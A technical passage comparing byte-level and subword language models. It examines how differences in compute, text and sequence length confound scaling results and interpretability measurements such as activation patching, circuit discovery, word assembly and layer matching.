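The recipe also affects performance. In ablations at this budget, hashing and superposition together lower BPB by 0.030 for the byte model and by 0.013 for the subword model. Hashing alone lowers the byte model's BPB by 0.011 and superposition alone by 0.006, so the combined gain is larger than the sum of the two separate gains. Hashing alone does nothing for the subword model. None of these ablations removes the wider convolution, so even the "plain" byte model has one advantage over its subword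 counterpart.

Comparisons at equal parameter counts need even more care because compute and text can still differ widely. At 339 million parameters, the fitted BPB is 1.024 for the byte model with both additions and 1.089 for the plain subword model. Each figure reflects the best use of that model's own budget, but the byte model used about 8.6 times as much compute and three times as much text. Without the additions, the byte model's lead at this size shrinks from 0.065 to 0.016. By one billion parameters the lead is gone, with the plain byte model at 1.003 and the plain subword model at 0.998.

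Wang and colleagues ran most of their other tests on a separate set of models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters. They say the byte and subword models of each size saw about the same amount of text. That is true of ordinary training, but superposition adds to the byte models' total. By the paper's settings, the one-billion-parameter byte model read about 159 billion bytes and the subword model about 96 billion. The byte model also used about 4.2 times as much compute. It averaged 54.3% on 21 question-answering tasks, compared with 52.8% for the subword model, but the extra text and compute could easily explain the difference.

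### Running the subword model four times

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that much of the byte models' advantage does come from extra compute. They built subword models that pass each text through the same stack of layers four times, feeding the output of each pass into the next. This keeps the number of parameters the same but raises compute to about the level of a byte model's. These models closed most of the BPB gap to the byte models and scored higher on question answering at every size tested, even though they were trained without superposition.

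The formula assumes that each layer runs once per position, so it doesn't apply to this design. With four passes, a subword model can match a flat byte model in layers, text and approximate compute. In the baker sentence, a 28-layer subword model with four passes produces 20 × 28 × 4 = 2,240 internal states, as many as a 28-layer byte model with one pass. The two models still differ in computational depth, because the subword model runs 112 steps at each of 20 positions and the byte model runs 28 steps at each of 80.

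Wang and colleagues also changed the byte models' compute by using layers in which each position uses eight of 64 small sub-networks, plus one that all positions use. Their model with one billion parameters active at each position, and 5.4 billion in total, had lower BPB than the ordinary three-billion-parameter subword model. A study using such models has to state which of these counts it matched.

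### A comparison at equal compute

In a 2026 ICML paper, Lee and colleagues used the same standard transformer for both kinds of model, so their results don't depend on additions like those above. They trained models with 48 million to 1.2 billion parameters, not counting vocabulary tables, at six compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The subword models used Llama 2's 32,000-entry tokenizer.

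To reach 1.0 BPB, the byte models needed 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and the subword models 2.9 × 10¹⁹, a ratio of 7.9. To reach 0.8 BPB, the byte models needed 2.7 × 10²¹ and the subword models 1.2 × 10²¹, a ratio of 2.3. Lee and colleagues extend this trend and expect the two to perform equally at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. That prediction is uncertain because it is more than six times their largest budget. The byte figure at 0.8 BPB is also a slight extrapolation.

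Other studies found gaps of a similar size. Slagle, using only 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, found that flat byte transformers could need roughly ten times the compute of subword models. Wang and colleagues' fits imply that a plain byte model needs about 5.2 times the compute to match the plain subword model in the table above, but only 1.9 times with superposition and hashing. The extra compute that byte models need therefore depends on the recipe and the scale. It also depends on the training task. Lee and colleagues also tested masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden units in any order. The byte versions needed about 34 times the compute to reach 1.2 BPB.

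Longer attention windows explain only part of the gap. When Lee and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same number of positions, so that attention used the same compute, the byte models still did worse at the lower budgets. But at equal amounts of text, the loss curves of ordinary byte and subword models nearly coincided. Wang and colleagues' fits also give similar results for the two kinds of model. With the same 28 layers and 40 billion bytes of text, the plain byte model is at 0.999 BPB and the plain subword model at 0.996. Matching layers and text therefore seems to give models of similar predictive ability at this scale, though in Wang and colleagues' example the byte model uses about 4.8 times the compute.

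Lee and colleagues also compared two byte models with the same subword model on seven multiple-choice tasks:

| Model | Parameters | Compute by the simple formula | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword | 717 million | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 46.2% |
| Byte, compute-matched | 180 million | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 41.7% |
| Byte, size-matched | 717 million | 8.1 × 10²⁰ | 44.2% |

Both byte models read 188 billion bytes, about 12% more than the subword model read, counting its tokens at Llama 2's average of 3.74 bytes each. The amounts of text are nearly equal, so one byte model differs from the subword model mainly in size and the other mainly in compute.

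An interpretability study could use the same design. Suppose both byte models scored higher than the subword model. Small size could explain the smaller model's result, and extra compute could explain the size-matched model's, but neither could explain both, so an effect of the input unit would become more likely. If only the size-matched byte model scored higher, its extra compute would be an obvious possible explanation.

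### How each budget could affect interpretability

All of these studies measured prediction or task performance. Any claim that the same budgets also affect a model's interpretability still rests mostly on inference, though indirect evidence supports parts of it.

Width could matter because networks seem to represent many more features than their states have dimensions. A feature in this sense is a direction in the state that corresponds to some property of the text, such as "past tense". If there are more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, and reading one feature picks up some of the others. Suppose that 50 other features are active at once, all equally strong and with random directions. The typical interference, as a share of the feature's own strength, is then

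> √(50 / 1,024) ≈ 0.22 at width 1,024, and √(50 / 512) ≈ 0.31 at width 512.

Halving a byte model's width to save compute could make its states harder to separate into features, regardless of how reading letters affects them. The effect could be smaller than chance would suggest, because trained networks can arrange their features better than chance and a narrower model may also represent fewer of them. The ByT5 team tested narrower layers but measured only task performance, so the test doesn't show whether narrowing makes features harder to separate.

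The amount of text could change which features form. A place name that occurs once in every billion bytes would appear about ten times in 10¹⁰ bytes of training text, but only two or three times in 2.5 × 10⁹ bytes. A model trained on the smaller amount may never form a feature for the place, and a test for that feature would then count against byte-level input even though the cause was a shortage of text. Dang and colleagues found higher probe accuracy in languages with a larger share of the training data, which is indirect evidence that the amount of text affects which features form. But languages differ in many other ways, and a probe's accuracy on grammar may not predict how well features can be described.

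Extra compute gives a researcher more steps to trace. In a 28-layer model, " bread" with its leading space produces 28 internal states if it is one subword token and 168 if it is six bytes. A researcher using activation patching would have six times as many states to test, and might find that no single one has much effect because the model spreads the computation across them. Alternatively, each step might do less and be easier to describe.

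The evidence on this link covers what the extra steps do, but not how easy they are to follow. The four-pass experiment suggests that additional steps improve prediction. Wang and colleagues' averaging experiment, in which a quarter of the layers could work on spans of about four bytes, suggests that some of a byte model's extra states are redundant. The four-pass subword model would be a useful third model in an interpretability study. If it were as hard to trace as the byte model, the difficulty would probably come from the amount of computation. If it were as easy to trace as an ordinary subword model, the byte model's difficulty would more likely come from the number of positions or the letters themselves than from extra computation alone.

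## What does a longer sequence do to an interpretability measurement?

Length can affect more than averages over positions. Many measurements also count or rank positions, so a byte model could process a sentence much as a subword model does and still get a different result. The table shows how the numbers change for the baker sentence. An attention head is one of several attention units that run in parallel in a layer, and a grid cell is one internal state that a researcher replaces during activation patching.

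| | Subword | Flat byte | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| Attention pairs per head | 210 | 3,240 | 15.4 |
| Cells in a 12-layer patching grid | 240 | 960 | 4 |

Each position can attend to itself and every earlier position, so a sequence of *n* positions has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 attention pairs. That number grows roughly with the square of the length.

### Why circuits look larger

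A circuit is a small subset of a model's connections that is enough to perform a task. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that scores each connection separately at each position. The method gives each head three connections for every attention pair. A model shaped like OpenAI's GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would have about 91,000 attention connections for the baker sentence in tokens and 1.4 million in bytes.

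Suppose "bread" appears again later in the text and a head copies it from the first occurrence. A subword model can do this with a single attention pair. A byte model might need six pairs if it attends to the first occurrence again for every letter, as in Wang and colleagues' copying test. Some of the extra pairs could reflect real extra work, since the byte model has to produce every letter, but the size of the circuit doesn't show how many.

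Distances also change. The two occurrences of " the" in the baker sentence are five tokens apart but 18 bytes apart. A researcher who calls a head "local" when it attends mostly within ten positions would count the link between them as local in the token model but not in the byte model. Measuring distance in bytes of text for both models avoids this.

### When an effect falls below the threshold

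Suppose that replacing the state at " bread" in one layer restores 30% of a subword model's original answer, and that in a byte model the same effect is spread evenly over six positions, at 5% each. A researcher who counts only effects above 10% would report an effect in the subword model and none in the byte model.

Thresholds that adapt to the data help only partly. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean effect. They patched each head at all positions together, but a researcher could apply the same rule to grid cells. If random noise in each cell has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the threshold is about 7% in the subword grid and 6% in the byte grid. The rule would almost always find the subword effect, but on average only about two of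 the six byte effects. It would also produce more false detections in the byte grid, because about 4.6% of normally distributed values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, which is 11 of the 240 subword cells and 44 of the 960 byte cells.

Experiments on subword models show that effects can be hidden in this way. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave a model a passage and a table that paired languages with symbols, and asked for the symbol of the passage's language. He then replaced some of the model's states with states from a run on a passage in another language. When he replaced only the state at the final position, the model chose the other language's symbol 2.5 percentage points more often than a comparable wrong symbol, which was within the noise. When he replaced the states at twelve positions, the difference was about 34 points. He did detect an effect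 of the final position alone when he used a continuous measure, the model's preference for the other language's symbol over the remaining wrong ones, instead of counting changed answers.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a similar case. Attention in layer 18 had no visible effect when the researchers patched the last position, but a prominent one when they patched all 34 positions. The paper suggests that several positions each contributed less than the threshold.

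Smaller effects are also harder to replicate. In one of Mazaheri's tasks, between 15 and 23 of 42 components had significant effects, depending on the random pairing of examples, and only 14 were significant under all four pairings. Most of the components that changed were single heads with very small effects. If a byte model spreads its effects over more positions, more of them will be too small to measure reliably. Averaging over more examples helps, but at the same noise level, a 5% effect needs 36 times as many examples as a 30% effect to reach the same relative precision.

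### Predictable letters

Positions also differ in how much the model has to decide there. Wang and colleagues measured this with the loss on each unit. They divided a subword token's loss by its length in bytes and assigned the result to each of those bytes. For their models with one billion parameters, the distributions were:

| Loss, in bits per byte | Share of text, byte model | Share of text, subword model |
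|---|---|---|
| At most 0.001 | 23.3% | 1.5% |
| At most 0.1 | 56.6% | 16.3% |
| Above 4 | 7.4% | 2.4% |
| Above 8 | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The byte model's prediction loss was close to zero on over half of the text and very high on a small share of it. BLT and H-Net, which also predict text byte by byte, had nearly the same distribution of loss.

Wang and colleagues say that high losses cluster near the boundaries of local structures the model has learned. For the spans in their averaging experiment, this is partly true by construction, because they started a new span wherever a smaller model had a high loss. A separate test avoids this problem by using the subword tokenizer's boundaries, which come from counts of neighbouring symbols, not from either model's losses. When they averaged the byte model's losses within each subword token, the resulting distribution closely matched the subword model's.

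Where the boundaries fall matters as well as how long the groups are. Averaging over fixed groups of four bytes left more bytes with losses near zero than averaging over tokens did. In the baker sentence, fixed groups would cut "warm bread" into pieces including "rm b" and "read", which separates the uncertain first letter of "bread" from the predictable letters that follow.

Here is how this can distort an interpretability score. Take the word " bread" and suppose that the byte model's losses, in bits, are:

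> space 0.10, b 4.00, r 1.50, e 0.30, a 0.08, d 0.02: total 6.00.

As Gigant and colleagues explain, the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bytes, so the byte losses add up exactly to the loss for the string. If a byte-level model's losses on a word total 6 bits, a subword model that predicts the word equally well as one token has a loss of 6 bits at a single position.

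Now suppose that in both models a state scores 0.50 on some interpretability measure when the next unit is uncertain and 0.95 when it is nearly certain. The subword model scores 0.50 for the word. The byte model scores 0.50 for "b" and "r" and 0.95 for the other four bytes, so its average is

> (2 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.95) / 6 = 0.80.

The byte model seems much easier to interpret because its average score includes many predictable letters, where its states are easier to describe. The two models score the same at positions where the continuation is uncertain. If states at predictable letters were harder to describe, the byte model would seem harder to interpret instead.

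Weighting the scores by loss lowers the byte model's average to 0.54. But the weights then depend on how well each model predicts, and words that a model predicts well hardly count.

### Measuring words instead of positions

Researchers can also weight each unit by its length in bytes. The comma in the baker sentence then counts for 1/80 of the average in both models. Long words count for more than short ones, so this method doesn't suit researchers who want every word to count equally. Byte weighting also leaves the distortion in the "bread" example unchanged, because every byte already has equal weight in the byte model's average of 0.80. Averaging the six scores within the word gives 0.80 again. Span averaging made the two loss distributions similar because losses can be added up. Most interpretability scores can't be added up, so researchers need to take one measurement of the whole span.

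In activation patching, this means replacing the states at all of a word's positions together. The baker sentence has 17 words and two punctuation marks. If each is one span, a 12-layer grid has 19 × 12 = 228 cells in both models, and an effect spread over six positions in the byte model appears in one cell. Researchers can also remove (ablate) a whole span's contributions to test whether the model depends on them. Neither result shows which character mattered. Patching " bread" also replaces six states in the byte model but only one in the subword model, so it may disturb the byte model more.

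Span patching also requires pairs of texts that line up. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models process drug names, kept only the 168 sets of prompts in which the names had the same number of tokens and the whole prompts did too. For a byte model, the swapped words must have the same number of letters. Replacing "bread" with "rice" moves every later letter by one position, even if both words are single tokens in the subword model. A comparison that uses only pairs aligned in both models therefore covers a narrower set of words. Wang and colleagues built their copying test entirely from five-letter words, as in "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily".

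Sampling one position per word is simpler. It also gives more accurate error bars, because neighbouring letters often have similar scores. If all four bytes of an average token had identical scores, 80 positions would give only as much information as 20, and a researcher who treated them as independent would report an error bar half as wide as it should be.

But a random letter of each word would still usually be a predictable one. The last letter is a more consistent choice, though its state is used for a different prediction from the state at a whole-word token. The subword model uses the state at " bread" to predict " woke", while the byte model uses the state at the final "d" only to predict a space, and the uncertain prediction of the next word comes at the space.

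In the lowest layers, the last letter may lack information about the rest of the word, as in the ByT5 probes. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B, information from the first token of a two-token word reaches the second mainly through attention in layer 1. Patching that attention output closed 53% of the gap between the two runs. Sampling one position would also hide how a byte model combines a word's letters.

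### Circuits over named spans

Haklay and colleagues offer a way to group positions when examples differ in length. They write a schema, which divides every example into named spans in a fixed order. In the prompt "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" could be the subject span, and "Black Plague" could fill the same span in another prompt. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Estimate the effect of every connection at every position.
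2. Add up the estimates for all connections that join the same two spans, and average over the examples.
3. Select a circuit from the span-level connections.
4. Turn each selected connection back into all the position-level connections it covers, remove everything else from the model, and check whether the answers stay the same.

Haklay and colleagues found that circuits that accounted for position matched the model's answers with far fewer connections than circuits that ignored it. Ignoring position is risky because positive and negative effects at different positions can cancel, and many small effects can outrank one large one. They ranked connections in GPT-2 small on a task of choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Allowing effects to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% between rankings from different subsets of the data.

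Byte models are especially prone to the problem of many small effects because they have more positions to sum over. Named spans give the byte and subword models the same list of places. The researcher should also measure the circuit's size in span-level connections. Haklay and colleagues report the number of position-level connections, which would make a byte circuit look larger even if its span-level diagram were identical to the subword model's.

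The method can't combine examples whose spans come in different orders, and it treats everything inside a span as a single position. In a task about years, a schema that put all four digits of the starting year in one span gave less faithful small circuits than a schema that separated the first two digits from the last two. Haklay and colleagues note that no standard exists for a correct schema. A researcher comparing two models also has to place span boundaries where both models have a token boundary, so no span can end in the middle of a subword token.

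### When summing effects goes wrong

Adding the effects of single letters is valid only if the letters act independently. In general,

> effect of the whole span = sum of the single effects + interaction.

Suppose the original text has "bread" and the altered text has "treat", which differ only in their first and last letters. Restoring just the "b" at the input gives "breat", and restoring just the "d" gives "tread". Neither is the original word, so the effect of restoring each letter alone could be close to zero, even though restoring both together brings back the whole answer.

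In higher layers the sum could be too large instead. If each of six positions holds a copy of the finished word, restoring any one of them may be enough, and adding their effects would count the same result six times. Ablating one position would understate the effect, because five copies would remain. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, patching any single component can change the decision even when ablating any single one does not.

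Several experiments on layers and heads have found large interactions. When Zhang and Nanda patched groups of three, five and ten neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peaks from adding single-layer effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing eleven related heads from GPT-2 small reduced the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects, 0.67. For random heads, the sum was about equal to the combined effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives a general formula in which the effect of patching a set of components includes interactions among them.

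None of these experiments patched the letters of a word. But a word's letters are more like the related heads than the random ones, so independence is a poor default assumption.

Summing is also unfair to the byte model. In the subword model, most words in the baker sentence are single tokens whose effects are measured directly, and only "reopened" requires a sum. In the byte model, every word requires a sum, which can miss interactions between bytes. Haklay and colleagues' estimates also leave out interactions because they use a linear approximation, although their final check on the whole circuit can reveal a bad selection.

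It is safer to patch whole spans together in both models, then patch single positions to see how much of each effect comes from interaction. For the baker sentence, this adds 228 runs to the byte model's 960. Attention weights, unlike patching effects, can be added across positions. The weights a head assigns from one position always sum to 1, so the total over the letters of an earlier word is exactly the share of attention that word receives. That share still doesn't measure the word's effect on the answer.

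### Context windows

If both models have a context window of 1,024 positions, the subword model reads about 4,096 bytes of text and the byte model reads 1,024. A name that recurs after 3,000 bytes appears twice in the subword model's window but only once in the byte model's. A feature or head that copies earlier names could look inactive in the byte model just because its window contains no earlier name to copy.

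Many models copy text with induction heads, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains with the sequence ABCAB. An earlier head marks C with information about the B before it. At the second B, the induction head uses that mark to find C, and the model predicts C next. In the baker sentence, "e" appears ten times and is followed by seven different characters, so a byte model probably has to match several letters to copy reliably. A test that looks for heads matching a single previous unit could therefore miss copying in a byte model, even when the windows cover the same text.

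Giving both models the same passages solves the window problem if both can handle them. But ByT5's training sequences covered only about a quarter as much text as mT5's, so testing ByT5 on longer passages wouldn't give it the same training in long-range copying. Wang and colleagues trained byte-level models with windows of 8,192 bytes and subword models with windows of 2,048 tokens. Their tokens average more than four bytes, so the subword window still covers about 14% more text.

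The researcher could instead shorten the subword model's passages to about 256 tokens to match 1,024 bytes. This takes little compute, but it excludes both models' long-range features from the comparison. Longer passages keep those features but require more compute, since four times as many positions means about 16 times as many attention pairs.

Even when both models' windows cover the same amount of text, the researcher should score the same parts of each passage. States near the beginning are computed from little earlier text, so the average could change if one model's sample includes a larger share of them. Scoring only the last 1,000 bytes of each passage, with identical text before them, removes that difference but leaves fewer states to measure.

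## Which layers of the two models should be compared?

Even after pooling results over the same words, a researcher still has to choose which layers to compare, because each word has a new internal state after every layer and scores can change greatly from one layer to the next. The obvious choice, comparing layer 10 with layer 10, may match layers that do different things. If a byte model spends several layers putting letters together, its layer 10 may do what a subword model does at layer 4. ByT5's late rise on morphology could come partly from such a delay.

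Word assembly, which researchers call detokenization, would cause the delay. In this step, a model combines several units into one representation of a word. Subword models must also do this for any word that the tokenizer splits, and most of the evidence about it comes from them.

### How a subword model assembles a word

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, combines tokens into words. They measured attention in 5,571 two-token words. In the first two or three layers, the second token attended strongly to the first, and that attention then fell by up to 90%. Single-token words attended less to the token before them at first, and more in later layers. The early attention therefore seems to gather information from a word's tokens at its last token.

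The feed-forward step, which transforms each position's vector separately, then supplies a representation of the whole word. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and checked whether the state at "ing" came to resemble the model's input vector for "eating". It did for 85% of the words. The rate fell to 18% when they removed the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. Removing the same number of random outputs had little or no effect.

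The removals also made the model less accurate. Before them, the model was right 88% of the time when asked for the capitals of countries whose names the researchers had split in two. Accuracy fell to 74% when the researchers removed outputs at random and to 41% when they removed the outputs that resembled the country's name.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* separates the two steps more cleanly, using pairs of split words that share a piece. When Llama2-7B processes "po | or", its state in the next-to-last layer closely resembles its state for the unsplit "poor". The resemblance is much weaker for "err | or" and "error". Since both splits end in "or", the difference must reach the last position through attention. In this setting, patching layer 1's attention output closed 53% of the gap. (Layer numbers start at zero, so layer 1 is the second.) In pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo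 | lder" and "fo | od", the same patch closed only 1% of the gap, while patching layer 1's feed-forward output closed 53%.

This attention does more than mix in ordinary context. When the researchers made the same patch between pairs like "the cat" and "a cat", where the model has no word to assemble, it closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words.

The two studies disagree about what the feed-forward step does. Kaplan and colleagues think it retrieves words from an inner lexicon. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* argues against a lookup, because the result changed smoothly when the researchers scaled layer 1's feed-forward output up and down. This is weak evidence, because scaling a vector that the layer had looked up whole would also change the result smoothly.

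For pairing layers the disagreement matters little, because both accounts put the gathering of pieces before their combination.

Models sometimes fail to assemble tokens into a word. Llama2-7B handles "ad | vanced" well, but when the word is split as "advance | d", it predicts "raft" and "iet" next, as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". In a byte model, the last token of every word is a single letter, so the model has to avoid this mistake on almost every word.

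### When is a word finished?

The layer at which assembly ends depends on the test. These results all come from Llama2-7B:

| Test at the word's last piece | Words tested | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the state closes 80% of the gap | Single-token words split in two | 2 |
| The model can repeat the word when given only the state | Words with several tokens | 5 to 7 |
| A probe tells real words from shuffled pieces | Words with several tokens | 13 |
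| The closest input vector is that of the unsplit word | Single-token words split into 2 to 5 pieces | 15 |

The first row comes from *Inside the LLM Word Factory* and the others from Kaplan and colleagues. The patching test identifies an early layer because it only requires the state to hold enough information for later layers to complete the processing. The last test is much stricter because it requires the state to resemble an input vector. The probe's accuracy was high and stable from about layer 6 to layer 20, so its peak of 89% at layer 13 is less meaningful than it seems.

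In the repetition test, the model could repeat 64% of words from the best layers, but it could not repeat 22.6% of words from any layer. Information about those words may stay spread over several positions, or the test may fail to detect it.

A researcher comparing two models has to use the same test on both, and not every test works on a byte model. The tests in the first and last rows compare a split word with its single-token form, which doesn't exist in a byte model. In the control with "the cat" and "a cat", the researchers instead measured how close the patched state came to the late state of the run that supplied the patch. The same measure would work for "poor" and "door" in a byte model.

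Even then, the landmark applies to different words in the two models. In the baker sentence, the subword model has to assemble only "reopened", while the byte model has to do this for every word longer than one letter.

### Word length and position encoding

More pieces take more layers to combine, but the increase slows as pieces are added. When the researchers artificially split single-token words, Llama2-7B passed the 80% mark at layer 2 for two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. The middle pieces help pass information along, and disrupting all of them lowered the similarity to the unsplit word by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. If byte models behave the same way, the six bytes of " bread" may need only a few more layers than two subword pieces would, though this extrapolates from a model that normally reads the test words whole.

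Position encoding, which is how a model represents the order of its input, seems to make a larger difference. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, so their match depends on the distance between positions. Learned absolute encoding adds a learned vector for each position. Across twelve subword models, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* puts assembly at 1 to 5 layers with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 with learned absolute encoding. For two-piece words, the six rotary models passed the 80% mark at layers 1 to 3.

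These released models differ in many ways, so position encoding may not be the whole cause. The closest pair is GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share a training collection and a tokenizer. GPT-J, with rotary encoding, passed the mark at layer 1 and GPT-Neo, with learned positions, at layer 5, but GPT-J is also more than four times as large. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that rotary encoding lets a head pick out the previous position in one step.

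Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) complicate that explanation in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. They studied GPT-2's first attention layer using only its weights. GPT-2 has learned position vectors, which contain a linear part and a wave-like part that together favour nearby tokens. Some heads also favour tokens that belong together, such as "sap" before "iens". So GPT-2 can already attend to the right pieces in its first layer, yet two larger versions of it did not pass the 80% mark until layer 7. The delay may come from combining the pieces, or the attention may be too spread out to bring enough information across at once.

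A matched pair needs the same position encoding. Otherwise, a byte model with learned position encodings could lag behind a subword model with rotary ones for reasons unrelated to bytes.

Other parts that mix neighbouring positions are harder to compare. In Wang and colleagues' models, the subword model's short filter spans four tokens, which average about 18 bytes in total, and the byte model's spans 16 bytes, so the two filters cover nearly the same amount of text but different numbers of positions. If both filters spanned four positions, the byte model could mix only four letters at a time and might need more layers to assemble a word.

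### Subword models that read letters

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* tests assembly under conditions closer to those of a byte model. The researchers fed three subword models single characters and looked for the usual tokens in their states. At each character they took the five vocabulary entries that best matched the state. The recovery score is the share of the text's usual tokens that appear anywhere among these guesses. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the results were:

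| Model | Accuracy with usual tokens | Change with characters, in points | Highest recovery score in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 | 69.9% |

The score is generous because an 80-character text allows up to 400 guesses, but a stricter version that counted only guesses from a token's own characters led to the same conclusions. A model's highest score doesn't predict how much accuracy it loses, since Qwen had the lowest recovery and lost the least accuracy. Long tokens explain some of Qwen's low score, as it recovered 86% of two-character tokens and 39% of those with five or more characters.

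Timing seems to matter more. Gemma recovered most tokens in early layers, while Llama recovered about a quarter of them early and most of the rest in middle to late layers. Within a model family, larger models recovered more tokens early and lost less accuracy. Qwen lost 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion. The depth at which a model recovers tokens can therefore depend on its size as well as its input.

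To test whether the models use the recovered words, the researchers subtracted each token's direction from the states at its characters, from a chosen layer through the last. Accuracy fell substantially when they started in early layers but hardly at all when they started late. In Llama, early removal greatly reduced accuracy even though only a quarter of the tokens were recoverable there. But starting earlier also alters more layers, so any disturbance would produce some of this pattern.

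An attention test partly avoids that problem. The researchers stopped the characters of each token from attending to one another in the first five layers only, and recovery fell in all three models on all four question sets. As written, their formula also stops each character from attending to itself, which could impair the models somewhat on its own. Masking from an early layer through the last one also lowered accuracy substantially, while starting the mask at a later layer lowered it much less.

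All this evidence supports the order that Kaplan and colleagues found, in which a model first gathers the pieces of a word and then uses the word. But the evidence comes from models that had learned their words as tokens. A byte model has no stored token vectors to recover, and it may assemble words at a different depth.

### The later layers of a byte model

The best evidence from a model trained on bytes is Wang and colleagues' copying test, in which attention in the middle layers concentrated near the ends of words. The pattern persisted when they replaced the spaces with other separators, including the word "and". But they used only ten phrases, and in the version without spaces a new word began every five letters, so attention at regular intervals could produce a similar pattern. They also rescaled the attention weights on the copied phrase to add up to 1, so the maps show where in the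 phrase attention went but not how much of a head's attention the phrase received.

Wang and colleagues tested whether layers can work on such gathered states by averaging the states in each span. They set the loss threshold for starting a new span so that the prompt had about one span per four units. They ran the chosen layers on the shortened sequence of span averages, then added the change these layers made back to the original states and ran the remaining layers on every unit.

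The byte model's performance began to recover when the first shortened layer was around layer 17 of 28, and was nearly normal when that layer was anywhere from 21 to 27. The subword model had no such recovery.

The contrast is less informative than it looks, because "four units" means four bytes in one model and four tokens in the other. The baker sentence would become 20 spans of about four bytes in the byte model and five spans of about 16 bytes in the subword model. With Wang and colleagues' tokenizer, a subword span would average about 18 bytes, or three to four words. Comparing equal amounts of text would mean merging about 18 bytes at a time in both models. With four-byte spans, the subword model would need hardly any merging, since its tokens are already about that long.

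Training could also favour the byte model, because only that model went through a superposition phase, in which it was trained on averages of four neighbouring input vectors. The effect may be small, because averaging input vectors is different from averaging states at layer 21, and normal training followed the phase. Repeating the test on a byte model trained without this phase, or on a subword model trained with it, would show whether the phase affects the result.

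A third possibility is that layers 21 to 27 do little on these tasks. The original states bypass the shortened layers, so spelling information survives even if those layers add nothing useful. Skipping all seven layers would show how much the averaged states contribute. If performance still stayed close to normal, the experiment would provide little evidence about what the layers work on.

The result supports the narrower claim that these layers don't need separate processing for each letter of the prompt. It doesn't show where word assembly ends, because the byte model may have whole words available long before layer 17 and still use individual letters in the layers between.

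### Four ways to pair layers

The simplest rule pairs layers with the same index. Even this can cause mistakes, because Wang and colleagues number layers from one and *Inside the LLM Word Factory* numbers them from zero. A second rule pairs layers at the same fraction of depth, which allows for models with different numbers of layers. A third pairs layers at the same functional landmark, such as the end of word assembly. The table, which numbers layers from zero, applies these rules to layer 2 of Llama2-7B, where that model passes the 80% mark for two-piece words.

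| Other model | Layers | Same index | Same fraction of depth | End of word assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

OPT-6.7B and Llama2-7B are both subword models with the same number of layers and the same width, so the first two rules pair the same layers. But the landmark is eight layers later in OPT, so a difference of that size between a byte model and a subword model would not by itself show that the input unit caused it.

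The rule for matching layers can create a difference in interpretability. Suppose a subword model and a byte model each have 28 layers, and the subword model finishes assembling words at layer 3 and the byte model at layer 9. Suppose also that in both models a state's interpretability score is 0.40 when assembly ends and rises by 0.02 with each further layer. At layer 13, the subword model scores 0.60 and the byte model 0.48. If the researcher instead compares the models ten layers after assembly ends in each, both score 0.60.

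A single landmark doesn't determine how to pair the other layers, though. The subword model has 25 layers after its landmark and the byte model has 19. Layer 13 is 40% of the way through the subword model's remaining layers, and the same point in the byte model is about layer 17, which scores 0.56. A second landmark near the output would help to choose between these two ways of counting.

The fourth rule pairs each layer with the most similar one in the other model. The researcher collects states for the same words from both models and compares every pair of layers. A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y hold the two layers' states, with one row per word and each column's mean subtracted, then

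> CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the two models can have different widths.

This rule doesn't require a theory of what the layers do, but it depends on which position represents the word. In late layers, the subword state at " bread" and the byte state at the final "d" are used to predict different things, so a search that uses only the "d" could miss the best match. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar states, so several pairs may score almost equally well. Choosing the most similar layers may also hide a real difference in interpretability, because it favours pairs whose states are organized alike.

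Which layers to compare depends on the effect being studied. A developer choosing between two models can compare the best layer of each, provided that one set of texts is used to select the layers and another to score them. A researcher who wants to know whether character input makes states more readable, apart from any delay, has a reason to match layers by the landmark. This controls for a mediator, since the input unit may cause the delay. In either case, scoring every layer and showing both curves lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on which layers are compared.

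### Patch-based models

In models such as BLT and H-Net, the layers of the large main network correspond to the layers of a subword model, because they run once per patch, as a subword model's layers run once per token. The local encoder handles much of what a tokenizer and input embedding table do in a subword model, and the local decoder handles much of what the output table does.

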